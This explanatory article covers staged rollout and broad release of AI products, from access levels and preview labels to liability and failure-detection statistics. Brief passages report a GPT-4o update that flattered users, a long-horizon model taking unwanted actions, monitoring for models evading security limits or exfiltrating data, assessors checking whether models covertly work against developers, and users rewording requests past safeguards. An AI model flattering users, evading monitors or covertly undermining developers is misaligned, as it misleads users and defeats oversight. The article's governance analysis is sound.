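# Staged rollout and broad release of AI products, and who is responsible when they fail

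## Ways of releasing an AI product, and the labels used

Staged rollout means giving people access to a product in steps and deciding before each step whether to continue. Broad release means opening the product to the general public, or to all customers, at once. AI companies do both, and in either case they often attach a preview label, which is any wording that marks a product as unfinished, such as "experimental", "beta" or "research preview". A company can use a preview label without staging the rollout, or stage the rollout without a label, though people tend to treat the two as one thing.

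The maker of a chatbot that answers questions about medicines could offer it as a "preview" to 500 vetted testers or to 100 million people. It could also sell it as a finished product to 500 customers, or open the finished product to everyone. The software is identical in all four cases. If one conversation in 100,000 ends with a dangerously wrong dose, and each person holds ten conversations, then 500 people hold 5,000 conversations and most likely none goes wrong. A hundred million people hold a billion conversations, and about 10,000 go wrong. Calling the chatbot a preview changes these numbers only to the extent that it makes people check the answers.

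The maker has made three choices: who has access, what to call the product, and which contract terms to attach. The terms set out whether the company promises that the service will work, whether it offers support, and what it will pay if something fails. They often match the label, but only because the company wrote them that way. The 500 testers might sign a contract with no promises while the 500 customers get guaranteed support, and the 100 million could get either.

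### Levels of access

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sorts access to AI systems into six levels, using systems that developers announced between 2018 and 2022. Two technical terms help explain the levels. A model's weights are the numbers it acquired in training, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. An API (application programming interface) lets a customer's software send requests to a model on somebody else's computers.

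| Level | What people outside the developer can do | Example at first release |
|---|---|---|
| Fully closed | Nothing directly; they may not know that the system exists | Google's image generator Imagen |
| Gradual or staged | Use more of the system as the developer releases it in steps | OpenAI's language model GPT-2 |
| Hosted | Type requests into a website or app and read the output | Midjourney, ChatGPT |
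| Cloud-based or API | Connect their own software to the model, and sometimes adapt it | GPT-3 |
| Downloadable | Copy the weights, then run and alter the model themselves | Meta's OPT-175B |
| Fully open | All of that, with the training data, code and documentation as well | BLOOM, from the BigScience research community |

At the lower levels of the table, outside researchers can examine more of the system, but the developer has less control over what people do with it. At the higher levels, risks are easier to contain, but a few large companies keep more of the power. Solaiman treats this as the central tension in release decisions and does not claim that one level is right. She also found that developers had closed or limited language models more often since GPT-2, and that the more powerful models from large companies tended to be closed.

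The staged level fits the scheme awkwardly because it describes movement over time, whereas the other five describe what an outsider can do on a given day. Solaiman classifies each system by its original release method, so GPT-2 counts as staged although anyone can now download it. Partnership on AI, an organisation that brings together companies, academics and civil society, handles this more neatly in *PAI’s Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment*. It lists four release types (open access, restricted API and hosted access, closed development, and research release) and asks a developer in the middle of a phased rollout to pick the current stage, then return to the guidance as the plan advances. On that view, a staged rollout either moves a system from one level to another or gives more people access at the same level.

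The level also does not determine how many people can use the product. A developer can gate a hosted service, admitting only those it has selected, or open it to the public. A hosted chatbot might be available to 500 testers or to 100 million people. When the developer has vetted the people or organisations it admits, this is called trusted access.

Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Release*, argued that even this leaves out too much, because making something available does not mean that people can use it. They split practical access into resourcing (the hardware and money a user needs), technical usability (the interfaces and skills) and utility (whether the system is useful to a given person, for instance in their language). Anyone may download the weights of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, subject to a licence, but they estimated that running it required at least $200,000 of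 processors at early 2025 prices, and about $300,000 for the full-precision version. GPT-4's weights were secret, but anyone could use the model through OpenAI's website or API, and OpenAI paid for the machines.

A closed model can therefore reach far more people than an open one. The gap is smaller than those prices suggest, since other companies host open models behind simple interfaces, and some small models run on a personal computer. Risk is best judged by how many people can use a system in practice, and for what. Solaiman and colleagues expect that as a system spreads, more people will benefit from it, more will misuse it, and monitoring it will take more work.

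### Withdrawing a release

A hosted model stays on computers that the developer controls or rents. Users send it text and receive only its output. The developer can withdraw the model by no longer answering requests, or carry out a rollback, which means withdrawing a version and restoring an earlier one, by sending the requests to the older model. Solaiman and colleagues note that a company can also identify individual users of an API and block them at any time. Developers routinely withdraw hosted models. Google lists several models on its Gemini API as shut down, including Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which it had offered as a state-of-the-art reasoning model. Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica, a language model, within three days, after critics pointed to dangers such as disinformation.

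A developer cannot take back published weights that people have downloaded. It can delete its own copy and ask hosting sites to do the same, which makes the weights harder for new users to get, but existing copies can keep running on machines the developer cannot see. People who have the weights can also remove safety controls such as content filters. Partnership on AI warns developers that they will in effect be unable to decommission systems that others build on open weights. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but the developer must learn of a violation before it can sue.

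Gating the download offers limited protection, because an approved recipient can pass the file on. Stability AI planned to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service before releasing the weights, but somebody leaked them 12 days after the hosted release began. A developer can therefore withdraw a hosted model only while its weights stay secure. Withdrawal also prevents only future errors, so if the medicine chatbot has already given out 10,000 wrong doses, switching it off does not correct them.

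The power to withdraw a hosted model has a drawback for customers, since the company can also change the model while they are using it. According to *Experimental models*, a Google documentation page from March 2025, the company could replace an experimental model with another without prior notice.

### What the labels mean

The words "alpha" and "beta" go back to IBM, whose staff by the 1950s ran an "A" test before announcing a product and a "B" test before manufacturing it. In ordinary usage today, an alpha is an early version of software, often with features missing, that a small group tries out. A beta has most or all of its features but still contains faults, and it goes to a wider group. "Experimental" usually marks something the company may change or drop at short notice. "Research preview" suggests an early look at an idea the company is still exploring. General availability is when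 a company offers a product as finished, with its normal terms and support.

These labels are habits of usage, and no common standard defines what a company promises customers by using one. The closest is the software-engineering vocabulary published by three international standards organisations (ISO/IEC/IEEE, 2017). It defines alpha testing as the first stage of testing before a product is considered ready for commercial or operational use, often done only by people inside the developing organisation. This definition describes a kind of test and does not oblige a company that sells an "alpha" to offer any particular access or terms. Companies do use the word differently. Google's cloud division, for example, offers alphas to invited customers outside the firm.

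The meaning of "preview" has varied the most. Google (2014) dropped the word from its cloud products, calling its own "preview" phases confusing, and replaced them with alpha and beta. The payments company Stripe did the opposite, and its *Release phases* explains that its previews were formerly called betas. Google's cloud division now uses "preview" again. It intends these products for test environments only, unless it states otherwise, and offers no support commitment or service-level agreement (a contractual promise about how reliably the service will run) for them. On the Gemini API, however, Google says a preview model "may be used for production", meaning in a live product with real customers, while experimental models are typically unsuitable for production.

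The terms attached to the "preview" label have been even stricter. A September 2025 version of Google's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products*, since replaced, barred customers from using such products commercially or showing the output to third parties without Google's written permission, which could be given in the product's documentation. Customers therefore could not tell from the label alone whether they were allowed to build a business on a Google model.

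Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines its labels in *Available beta and research preview features* (2026). A research preview is earlier in development and more likely to change significantly than a beta, which is stable enough for regular use. The page lists Claude Managed Agents, a service for running AI agents, as a research preview, but according to Anthropic's *Release notes*, developers who use it must send a "beta header" with each request.

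Products with the same label can be open to very different numbers of people. The Anthropic notes describe Claude Mythos Preview as a "gated research preview" for defensive cybersecurity work, open by invitation only. Later in 2026, Anthropic also used "research preview" for Claude Duet, a feature for paying subscribers, and OpenAI had used it in 2022 when it launched ChatGPT to the general public. A beta can be just as widely available, even when the stakes for its users are high. For example, Anthropic released Personal Finance, which connects Claude to a person's bank, loan and investment accounts, as a beta for US subscribers on three of its paid plans.

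General availability also doesn't always mean that every customer can use a product. Google's cloud division says that its generally available products are open to all customers, but Google's *Launch stages*, which covers its maps products, says that generally available products "may not be universally available". Some of Stripe's generally available features still require customers to ask for access. The imagined example of a finished product for 500 customers is therefore realistic.

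Contracts can also treat different release labels alike. OpenAI's *Service terms*, as updated in November 2026, group everything the company offers on an alpha, preview, early access or beta basis into one category, "Beta Services", and apply the same rules to all of it.

### The parties, and some legal terms

A dispute over harm from an AI product usually concerns the conduct or injury of up to four parties. The developer built the model. The deployer offers it to others in its own product or service. The user operates the product. A bystander is harmed without having used the product or agreed to its terms. Suppose a pharmacy chain puts the medicine chatbot into its app, and a customer asks about a dose for her father. The AI company is the developer, the pharmacy is the deployer, the customer is the user, and the father, who takes the pills, is the bystander. One company can be both developer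 and deployer, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT. Solaiman and colleagues count a wider group of affected people, including researchers and regulators.

The European Union's AI Act uses labels that do not exactly match those above. In the definitions reproduced by the Bundesnetzagentur, a German federal regulator, a "provider" develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A "deployer" uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A law firm whose staff use a chatbot is thus a deployer under the Act and a user in the sense above, while a pharmacy that markets the chatbot under its own brand might count as a provider. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a product is on the market when a company supplies it commercially, "whether in return for payment or free of charge".

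Five legal ideas decide most disputes over who pays. The details vary between countries and between US states, but one example can illustrate all five. The lid of an electric kettle springs open and scalds somebody.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. It applies if the manufacturer skipped a test of the latch that a careful manufacturer would have run. Under strict product liability, the manufacturer is liable if the latch was defective when it left the factory and the defect caused the burn, even if the manufacturer was careful and tested the latch thoroughly. Failure to warn covers a danger that the seller knew of, or should have known of, and did not disclose. For example, the latch may be sound, but the lid opens whenever somebody overfills the kettle and the instructions never mention it. A warning has to identify the danger to be of much use,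 but a buyer learns from a preview label such as "beta" only that something may go wrong.

A disclaimer, such as "sold as is" on the kettle's box, states that the seller does not promise certain things or will not accept certain losses. OpenAI offers its Beta Services "as is" and disclaims all warranties for them, except to the extent prohibited by law. That exception matters because many legal systems will not let a seller disclaim liability for injuring a consumer. OpenAI also excludes Beta Services from any indemnity, which is a promise to pay another party's losses or legal costs. A disclaimer is part of a contract, so it generally does not bind a guest in the kitchen who did not buy the kettle or agree to its terms.

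Under comparative fault, a court assigns each party a percentage of the responsibility for a harm. If a burn from a kettle cost the victim $10,000, and the court finds that he caused 30 per cent of the harm by filling the kettle past a clearly marked line, he recovers $7,000. In some US states he would recover nothing if his share were 50 per cent or more, and in others only if it were more than 50 per cent.

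## How a staged rollout is run

A company that stages a rollout repeats the same cycle several times. It chooses a group, decides what must be true before anyone else gets access, releases the product to that group and watches what happens. Then it widens access, leaves it unchanged, or rolls the product back. Software companies worked this way long before they sold AI. Engineers call a small first release a "canary", after the birds that miners took underground to detect gas. In AI, the best-known early case is a language model that OpenAI announced in 2019.

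### GPT-2 in 2019

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. Its largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, which are the numbers that make up a model's weights. When OpenAI announced the model on 14 February 2019, it published only a small version with 124 million parameters, because it feared that people would use the largest one to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale. It published a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million on 20 August, and the full model on 5 November. (OpenAI first gave the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, and older accounts still use those figures.)

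Anyone could download each version on the day it came out, so OpenAI was limiting how capable the public model was at each stage, not how many people could have it. It also gave selected outside researchers early access to the larger versions. In its May update, OpenAI listed what it would weigh before each step: how easily people could generate coherent text with the model, how much human effort that took, how soon someone else was likely to publish an equivalent, and whether anyone had misused the versions already out. In November it reported no strong evidence of misuse. People surveyed by Cornell University researchers had rated the credibility of the full model's output at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the previous version, and OpenAI treated the small difference as a reason to release the full model.

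The absence of reported misuse was fairly weak evidence, since OpenAI could not see what people did with the copies they downloaded. OpenAI also did not fully control the timing, because Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen of Brown University trained and published a model of the same size in August 2019, more than two months before OpenAI released the original.

The steps below mostly concern hosted products, which a developer can still withdraw.

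### Choosing the first group

The first group to use a new model is now usually the developer's own staff. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with different safeguards in each phase. During research, the model runs in a sandbox, a computer environment closed off from other systems. Once employees start using the model, they can let it reach the wider internet and the company's Slack messages, code and internal infrastructure, which raises the risk, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news summary of the post. OpenAI then relies less on isolation and more on the model's alignment (how reliably it does what people intend) and on live monitoring for attempts to evade security limits or send data to unauthorised places.

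Even a company's whole staff can be too large a group to start with. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had delayed full internal deployment of one frontier model and limited its use while testing continued (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

The choice of first users outside the company depends on which harm the developer fears most. If a model could help someone break into computer systems, a sensible first group is people the developer can identify who defend such systems. Google took this approach with Gemini 4 Argon, announced on 30 September 2026. According to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*, access began with selected cybersecurity partners in a programme called Fairwind. Google vets each organisation, admits only approved teams within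 it, and forbids partners to resell or share their access. Anthropic's gated preview of Claude Mythos followed similar reasoning.

A government may also influence who gets access first. Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI will initially only release ChatGPT 5.6 to government-approved customers*, reported in June that the US government's approval would determine who got GPT-5.6 first. The article's subheading, "So much for voluntary review", suggests that OpenAI may not have been entirely free to choose otherwise.

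The most common mistake at this step is probably to pick a group that differs too much from later users. Suppose the pharmacy chain from the earlier example tries its medicine chatbot on 500 pharmacists. They will notice a wrong dose that a customer would have taken, but they won't ask the confused questions that a frightened parent might, so some errors will never come up. Employees have a related weakness because they know how the product is supposed to work. A careful company would include some ordinary customers in an early group and have experts read their conversations.

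### Setting the conditions for going on

A usable condition for expanding the rollout specifies a measurement, a threshold, a minimum period and the person who decides. The company should write it before the release, because once customers are waiting and the marketing department has a date, people can easily find reasons to discount a disappointing result.

Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, describe the release decision as the outcome of a loop. Engineers look for sources of risk, evaluate them, choose measures to reduce them and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, they change the product or its safeguards and repeat the process, which continues after the product reaches the market. Gipiškis and colleagues consider judging acceptability arguably the hardest part, because it is partly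 a moral question. In their view, under the EU's AI Act, safety engineers and their managers should find out what society as a whole accepts rather than settle the moral question alone. Engineers in older industries can often look up the acceptable level of risk in an approved standard, but those working on general-purpose AI cannot.

Developers mostly set their own risk thresholds. SiliconANGLE (2025) described an OpenAI job listing for a head of preparedness, whose duties include setting these thresholds and determining when a model needs more safeguards or restrictions on its deployment. This work informs OpenAI's decisions about whether and how to release a model. Amodei wants a law that would give regulators part of this power. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that, under his proposal, regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use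 that posed an unacceptable risk. Frontier companies would have to assess a new model when they began training it, when they began using it internally, and at launch.

OpenAI has started to apply conditions to training as well as release. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful results. Ideally, this documentation would be a safety case, a structured argument from evidence about the risk, like those used in safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an aspiration and acknowledges that the argument will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as it is in those industries.

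OpenAI has already used this approach. In August 2026, its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* announced that the company was holding back its largest planned run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check the safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. OpenAI lifted the hold on 28 August, according to its later post *Path to Astra*. Starting with smaller runs is good practice, but "more evidence" is too vague a condition for an outsider to tell how much would have been enough.

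Anthropic's pause on new releases has a similar problem. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei writes that whether a company loses control of a model depends partly on whether its developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong". In a passage that Johnson quotes, he writes that Anthropic had recently paused general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which are programs that screen a model's inputs and outputs for signs of dangerous use. The company had found them below the standard that more capable models require. The passage gives no date or score that the classifiers must meet.

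Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* describes two decisions. Anthropic delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks, from November to January, and it paused releases without stating for how long. Johnson's headline and article present this as a six-week delay, but Scripps News' version fits the quoted passage better. Diario TI adds that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, so Anthropic can still change them.

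### Releasing and monitoring

A company releases a hosted product to part of the public mainly by controlling which version handles each user's requests. One common method gives every account a fixed number from 0 to 99. The service sends requests from accounts numbered 0 to the new model and all others to the old one, so about 1 per cent of customers get the new version. To reach 10 per cent, the company changes the rule to cover the numbers 0 to 9, and the first users keep the new model. Because the numbers are fixed, users don't switch back and forth between models. The company can compare the two groups over the same days. If complaints about the medicine chatbot double only among users of the new version, the new version is probably the cause, whereas a doubling in both groups may have another cause, such as a wave of flu.

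An even more cautious step is shadow testing, in which the company runs the new model on copies of real requests and stores its answers without showing them to anyone. This shows what the model would have written, but not what people would have done with the answers.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists several sources of information that matter after release: model evaluations, outside research, consultation with internal and external experts, experience with other deployed models, post-release monitoring and investigations of serious incidents. For a chatbot, monitoring might combine automatic flags, a sample of conversations that people read, and complaints. Each has gaps. A classifier flags only the kinds of problem it was trained to recognise. Privacy promises may limit how many conversations staff can read. And a customer who believes the chatbot when it gives a wrong dose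 has no reason to complain.

A developer that monitors its own product also has an incentive not to find problems. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training. Depending on what they need, the assessors can see source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the engineers responsible. Outside testers normally get much less access. But as ITPro describes their role, the assessors only investigate and report, and OpenAI still decides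 whether to release a model.

Monitoring also has to be quick. The number of bad answers customers receive before a rollback is roughly the number of users, times the conversations each has per day, times the error rate, times the days until the company withdraws the version. Suppose an update makes the medicine chatbot recommend a dangerous dose in one conversation out of 1,000. Each customer has one conversation a day, and the pharmacy needs four days to notice and switch back. If 20,000 customers have the update, they receive about 80 dangerous answers. If all 2 million have it, they receive about 8,000. With a one-day response, the 2 million customers would receive about 2,000, which is still 25 times as many as the smaller group received in four days.

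### Widening, holding and rolling back

Google widened access to Gemini 4 Argon about two weeks after announcing it. According to Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users*, developers and businesses worldwide could use the model through Google's paid API, and Pro and Ultra subscribers could use it in the Gemini app, but people on the free plan still had no access. Google had announced in September that paying API customers and Ultra subscribers would get access first, but had not given a date.

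Google had vetted the Fairwind partners, but the second, larger group of users mainly had to pay. Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app* gives the price of the Pro plan as $20 a month in the US. A subscription fee limits the number of users but would do little to deter a criminal. Google kept one restriction. The News International's *Google's flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon is here* reports that vetted defenders get a version of Argon with specialised cybersecurity capabilities, and that Google planned to admit hundreds more partners to the programme.

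What Google learned in the two weeks is less clear. Digital Trends notes that Google was still testing the model during that time, but the results in the article are about usefulness. Google said, for example, that the model had increased code submissions by its internal AI agents by more than 35 per cent. Such figures may justify selling a product more widely, but they are not evidence of whether wider access is safe.

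When a result falls short, the company can stop admitting new users until it understands the cause. Sometimes it has to remove access from existing users. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes such a case, in which OpenAI staff had limited use of a model trained to work on one task for a long time. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, notes that the model had worked on open-ended mathematics, where OpenAI credited it with disproving a conjecture of Paul Erdős. The persistence that made this possible also gave the model more opportunities to take unwanted actions, and OpenAI saw failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed.

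OpenAI paused access and turned the failures into new tests. It also worked on the model's alignment over long tasks, gave users more visibility and control, and began to monitor whole sequences of actions, since a series of steps can be harmful even if each looks harmless alone. Then it restored access, again on a limited basis, which made sense because the repairs were as untested in real use as the original model had been.

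A company can also hold back a model before its public launch. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns its researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. The halt depended on managers being willing to listen when staff objected.

OpenAI has built a system called Control Room that, according to IT之家, can stop further model output in research work within 35 seconds of an order. It is built into the infrastructure that runs the models, so it works even if a research project has no working off switch of its own. Someone still has to decide to give the order, which usually takes much longer.

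An update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, shows how the decision can go wrong. OpenAI rolled the update out on 24 and 25 April 2025, and it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company admitted that some expert testers had found the model's behaviour slightly off. But the update did well in standard evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead. By Sunday 27 April it had concluded that the update was a mistake, and the next day it began a full rollback, which took about a day.

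OpenAI had followed most of the procedure, with a small trial, expert testers and a working way to roll back the release. But the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people tend to like flattery, so the model's fault improved its results. The company also had no settled rule for what to do when the experts disagreed with the trial results. A sensible rule would make stopping easier than continuing by letting any one of several named people order a hold or a rollback, but requiring all of them to agree to a wider release.

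To make a rollback possible, the developer also has to keep the old version running. Even then, deployers may have adjusted their own software to the new version. A pharmacy that had rewritten its instructions to suit the new model, for example, could find that the old one handles them badly. The developer should therefore rehearse a rollback before it needs one.

### Ways of dividing the steps

Rollouts differ in what the company limits at each step. Most combine at least two of the methods below.

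| What the company limits | Advantage | Main weakness | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of users | A random group resembles the later users, and the company can compare it with people on the old version | The group may include people who intend harm | A new model for 1 per cent of accounts |
| Trust | The company knows who has access and can exclude likely attackers | Vetted experts behave differently from the public | Gemini 4 Argon in September 2026 |
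| Features or capability | Many people benefit while the riskiest abilities stay restricted | The company learns little about how the public would use what it withholds | GPT-2 |
| Region | The company can work with one language and one legal system at first | Results may not carry over to other countries | Anthropic's Personal Finance, for US subscribers |
| Time | Slow problems have a chance to appear | Waiting achieves little unless somebody is testing | Anthropic's 14-day wait before research use |

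GPT-6 Astra combined several of these. OpenAI began releasing it on 3 September 2026 to a limited set of organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow within days. Only a small group of testers got the full cybersecurity capabilities, as Axios reported that month in "OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools". Everyone else got a version that refuses advanced requests in cybersecurity, the area that worried OpenAI most. If the model still has the ability, this restriction works only as long as users cannot find a wording that gets past the safeguards.

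Staging by time is the simplest method to announce and to verify. Scripps News reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained model in research on future models. For a much more capable model, Amodei's proposed law would require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend, with an exception for safety work. A fixed wait protects testers from a manager who wants to launch sooner, but it doesn't ensure that the model gets much use in that time. Two weeks of heavy use by 200 people could be a better test than two months of almost no use, so a plan should set a minimum amount of use as well as a minimum time.

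### A sample rollout plan

The following plan and its numbers are invented. The pharmacy chain wants to release a new version of its medicine chatbot to 2 million customers. It counts an answer as a serious error if a pharmacist who reads the conversation concludes that following the advice could have put the patient in hospital.

| Step | Who has access | Minimum time and checking | Widen if | Roll back if |
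|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 employees | 2 weeks; 10,000 test questions with known answers | At most 1 serious error | 5 or more |
| 2 | 500 vetted testers, half of them ordinary patients | 4 weeks; pharmacists read at least 5,000 conversations | No serious errors | 2 or more, or any injury |
| 3 | 20,000 customers chosen at random (1 per cent) | 4 weeks; pharmacists read 10,000 conversations chosen at random | At most 1 serious error | 4 or more, or any injury |
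| 4 | 200,000 customers chosen at random (10 per cent) | 6 weeks; pharmacists read 20,000 conversations chosen at random | At most 2 serious errors | 6 or more, or any injury |
| 5 | All 2 million customers | No end date; pharmacists read 10,000 random conversations a month | Not applicable | 4 or more in a month, or any injury |

Any result between the last two columns means a hold. For instance, if the pharmacists find three serious errors at step 3, nobody new gets access until the developer has found the cause and tested a repair. Step 3 then starts over, because the earlier conversations came from the version before the repair.

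The pharmacists also investigate every complaint, but they leave errors found that way out of the count because people who complain are not a random sample. A newspaper article about the chatbot could double the complaints even if its answers hadn't changed. The company does a rollback if the chatbot's advice appears to have caused an injury, no matter how the company hears of it.

The head pharmacist, the developer's safety lead and an outside doctor must all agree before the company widens access. Any of them can order a rollback alone, at any hour. The sales director receives the same figures but has no vote.

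These conditions still allow considerable harm. At steps 3 and 4, the company may continue with one serious error in 10,000 conversations. If 2 million customers then hold ten conversations each, a chatbot that only just passed would give about 2,000 answers that could put somebody in hospital. Whether this is acceptable depends partly on how often the pharmacy's own staff make such mistakes today, which the company should find out before step 1. If it decides to accept only one serious error in 100,000 conversations, reading 20,000 conversations will no longer be enough.

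## Which failures a limited release can detect

A trial reveals a failure only if the failure happens during the trial and somebody notices it. Let p be the chance that any one conversation goes wrong, and n the number of conversations in the trial. One conversation goes well with probability 1 − p, and all n go well with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore:

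1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose the pharmacy's chatbot gives a dangerous dose once in 100,000 conversations. Pharmacists who read 20,000 conversations, as in step 4 of the sample plan, have an 18 per cent chance of finding at least one such answer. For a 95 per cent chance, they would have to read about 300,000.

A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same result in reverse. If n independent trials produce no failures, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. This bound is the failure rate p at which n trials would have a 1-in-20 chance of producing no failures, so (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. The true rate may be much lower, or zero, but n trials without a failure do not show that.

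| Conversations checked, with no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day at that rate, with a billion conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 333 | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,333 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,333 | 3,000 |
| 100 million | 1 in 33 million | 30 |

Even if a team of pharmacists spent weeks reading 10,000 conversations and found no failures, there could still be 300,000 failures a day. The volume in the last column is realistic. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) notes that people query language models billions of times a day.

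The bound is looser if the trial had any failures. The 3 becomes about 4.7 after one failure and 6.3 after two. The sample plan lets the pharmacy move to full release after two serious errors in 20,000 conversations. Based on that step alone, the true rate could be as high as 1 in 3,200, and the 20 million conversations that follow could contain about 6,300 serious errors, compared with 2,000 at the observed rate.

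Reviewers also miss failures. If they recognise only a fraction d of the failures they see, the bound becomes 3/(n × d). For example, if they recognise one failure in ten and find none in 10,000 conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 333. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar allowance in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), when they searched about 700,000 ChatGPT responses for new kinds of misbehaviour after the release of GPT-5.4. They assumed that their audit would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once. They could therefore rule out only new kinds more common than about 1 in 35,000, whereas the rule of three would give a bound of 1 in 233,000.

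### What staging saves

Since small trials miss so much, the main benefit of a staged rollout is that fewer people are exposed while the company finds and fixes a problem. Suppose a model would have a billion conversations a day at full release, one in a million ends in a harmful failure, and each failure has a 1 in 10 chance of being recognised. Once the company recognises one, it needs three days to roll the model back.

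At any rollout size, ten failures happen on average up to and including the first recognised one, just as it takes ten rolls on average to get a particular number on a ten-sided die. The rollout size affects how long those ten failures take to happen and how many more happen in the following three days.

| Share of users with access | Failures a day | Average wait for the first recognised failure | Failures up to that point | Failures in the next three days |
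|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 14 minutes | 10 | 3,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 2.4 hours | 10 | 300 |
| 1% | 10 | 1 day | 10 | 30 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 100 days | 10 | 0.3 |

The expected total number of failures is 1/d + N × p × t, where N is the number of conversations a day and t is the number of days from recognition to rollback. Staging reduces only the second term. The total is 40 at 1 per cent access, compared with 3,010 at full release.

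The option in the last row of the table looks best only if the company is willing to wait 100 days. If it watches 0.01 per cent of users for just a week, it has about a 7 per cent chance of recognising a failure, and if it misses the failure, it will probably release the faulty version to everyone. With 1 per cent of users, a week is almost certainly enough. Under these assumptions, a 95 per cent chance of recognising the failure within a week requires about 0.4 per cent of users, or 4.3 million conversations a day.

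A fast rollback can prevent many of the same failures as a staged release. If the company could withdraw the model within an hour of recognising a failure, a full release would cause about 52 failures, not many more than the staged one. In practice, companies rarely roll back after a single report. If the company waits for five reports, about 50 failures will have happened by then at any rollout size. Neither staging nor a fast rollback is adequate for a harm that nobody would accept even once, such as real help with a biological weapon, because both rely on the harm happening before the company finds the fault.

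### Harms that take weeks to surface

The table assumes that a failure is visible as soon as it happens. Suppose instead that each harmful answer, such as a dose that slowly damages the kidneys, takes three weeks to show its effects. The company gives 1 per cent of users access for a week, sees nothing wrong and opens the version to everyone. The first harm appears two weeks later, the company recognises a case about a day after that, and it completes the rollback around day 25. By then the version has been fully available for 18 days and has caused about 18,000 failures, nearly all of which have not yet shown their effects.

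An immediate full release would have caused about 24,000 failures, so the week at 1 per cent prevented only a quarter of them. If the company had stayed at 1 per cent for four weeks, it would have discovered the problem on the same day, but after only about 250 failures. A stage therefore has to last long enough for the harm to appear and for the company to recognise it.

Outside testing before a release is often shorter than that. The Substack writer miclchen collected the published figures in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, using an AI model for most of the research and checking some entries by hand. METR had seven days with an early version of GPT-4.5, about one week for most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and three weeks for GPT-5. The UK's AI Security Institute had eight days with Claude Opus 4.5 and three working days with Claude Opus 4.6. Apollo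 Research declined to give a formal assessment of Opus 4.6 because it expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop. Many developers do not disclose how long outsiders had, so these cases may not be typical.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes at least 20 business days of testing as appropriate for most systemic risks. None of the test periods that miclchen lists for 2025 and 2026 is that long. More time would help testers design better experiments, but even 20 business days of laboratory testing would not show how a month of AI advice affects a patient.

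### Where the formulas fail

The calculations so far assume that conversations in the trial and the full release are independent draws from the same pool. Early users often differ from later ones, as with the 500 pharmacists, who never ask the questions a frightened parent would. Choosing users at random solves much of this, but the sample will still include few conversations from rare groups. If 1 per cent of customers' conversations concern infants, a random sample of 10,000 contains about 100 of them. If none of the 10,000 contains a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 in 3,333 for conversations in general, but it is much higher, at 1 in 33, for those about infants.

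A random sample also reflects only the period when the company takes it. Students, for example, ask different questions in exam season. Williams and colleagues followed 20 kinds of misbehaviour in ChatGPT and found that the typical rate varied more during one model's time in service than it changed from one model to the next. Last month's figures are therefore a poor baseline for this week's trial. Changes to the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model, may account for some of the variation.

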